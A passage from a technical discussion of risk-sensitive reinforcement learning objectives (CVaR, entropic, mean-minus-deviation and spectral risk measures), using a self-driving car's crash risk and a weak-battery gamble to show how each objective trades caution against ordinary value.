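In each of these objectives, a single setting controls how cautious the agent is about everything, from crashes to minor delays. Suppose the passenger accepts a crash risk of up to 1 in 20,000, and a crash is valued at −50. Under CVaR, the highest acceptable crash risk is α/6, so α has to be 0.0003. The entropic objective needs θ = 0.195, and the third objective needs k = 23.6. The designer could also keep expected return and lower the value of a crash to −199,990.

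All four now rank crashes the same way, but they differ on a harmless gamble, such as relying on an old battery that gives the car an even chance of starting. If the car starts, the passenger arrives safely, for a return of 10. If it doesn't, they stay at home, for a return of 0.

| Objective, set to a crash threshold of 1 in 20,000 | Score for an even chance of 10 or 0 |
|---|---|
| Expected return, crash at −199,990 | 5 |
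| Entropic, θ = 0.195 | 2.9 |
| CVaR, α = 0.0003 | 0 |
| Mean minus k standard deviations, k = 23.6 | −113 |

Under CVaR, the even chance is worth no more than staying at home. That would hold even if the battery failed only once in 1,000 mornings, because the worst 0.03% of cases would still all be failures. The last score is absurd because it ranks a battery that might not start below a guaranteed crash, which scores −50. The entropic agent is less extreme, but it still values the gamble at little more than half its average.

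A mixture can soften this. *Beyond CVaR* (2025) studies spectral risk measures, which count every case but give worse ones more weight. For example, a designer could put 90% of the weight on expected return and 10% on the average of the worst tenth of cases. The drive then scores 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × (−50) = −1.4, so the car stays parked, while the even chance of 10 or 0 still scores 4.5. However, the car would still drive if the chance of a crash were below about 1 in 11, and the designer must choose two numbers instead of one.

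These objectives suit returns that measure a quantity, such as minutes or money. Values from standard gambles already reflect the stakeholder's caution, so applying these objectives to them would count it twice.

Someone also has to choose the level of caution, α, and its effect depends on the reward values. With a crash reward of −50, α = 0.01 gives a crash threshold of 1 in 600. If the designer lowers that reward to −500, the same α gives a threshold of 1 in 5,100.

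Vamplew and colleagues suggest leaving the choice of α to the people affected. The designer trains policies for many levels of α, and the user picks one after seeing how each behaves. The algorithms above make this practical because they cover all levels in one run. A passenger probably has no opinion about whether α should be 0.01 or 0.001, so the designer would need to describe each policy by its crash rate, its travel times and how often it does not set out.
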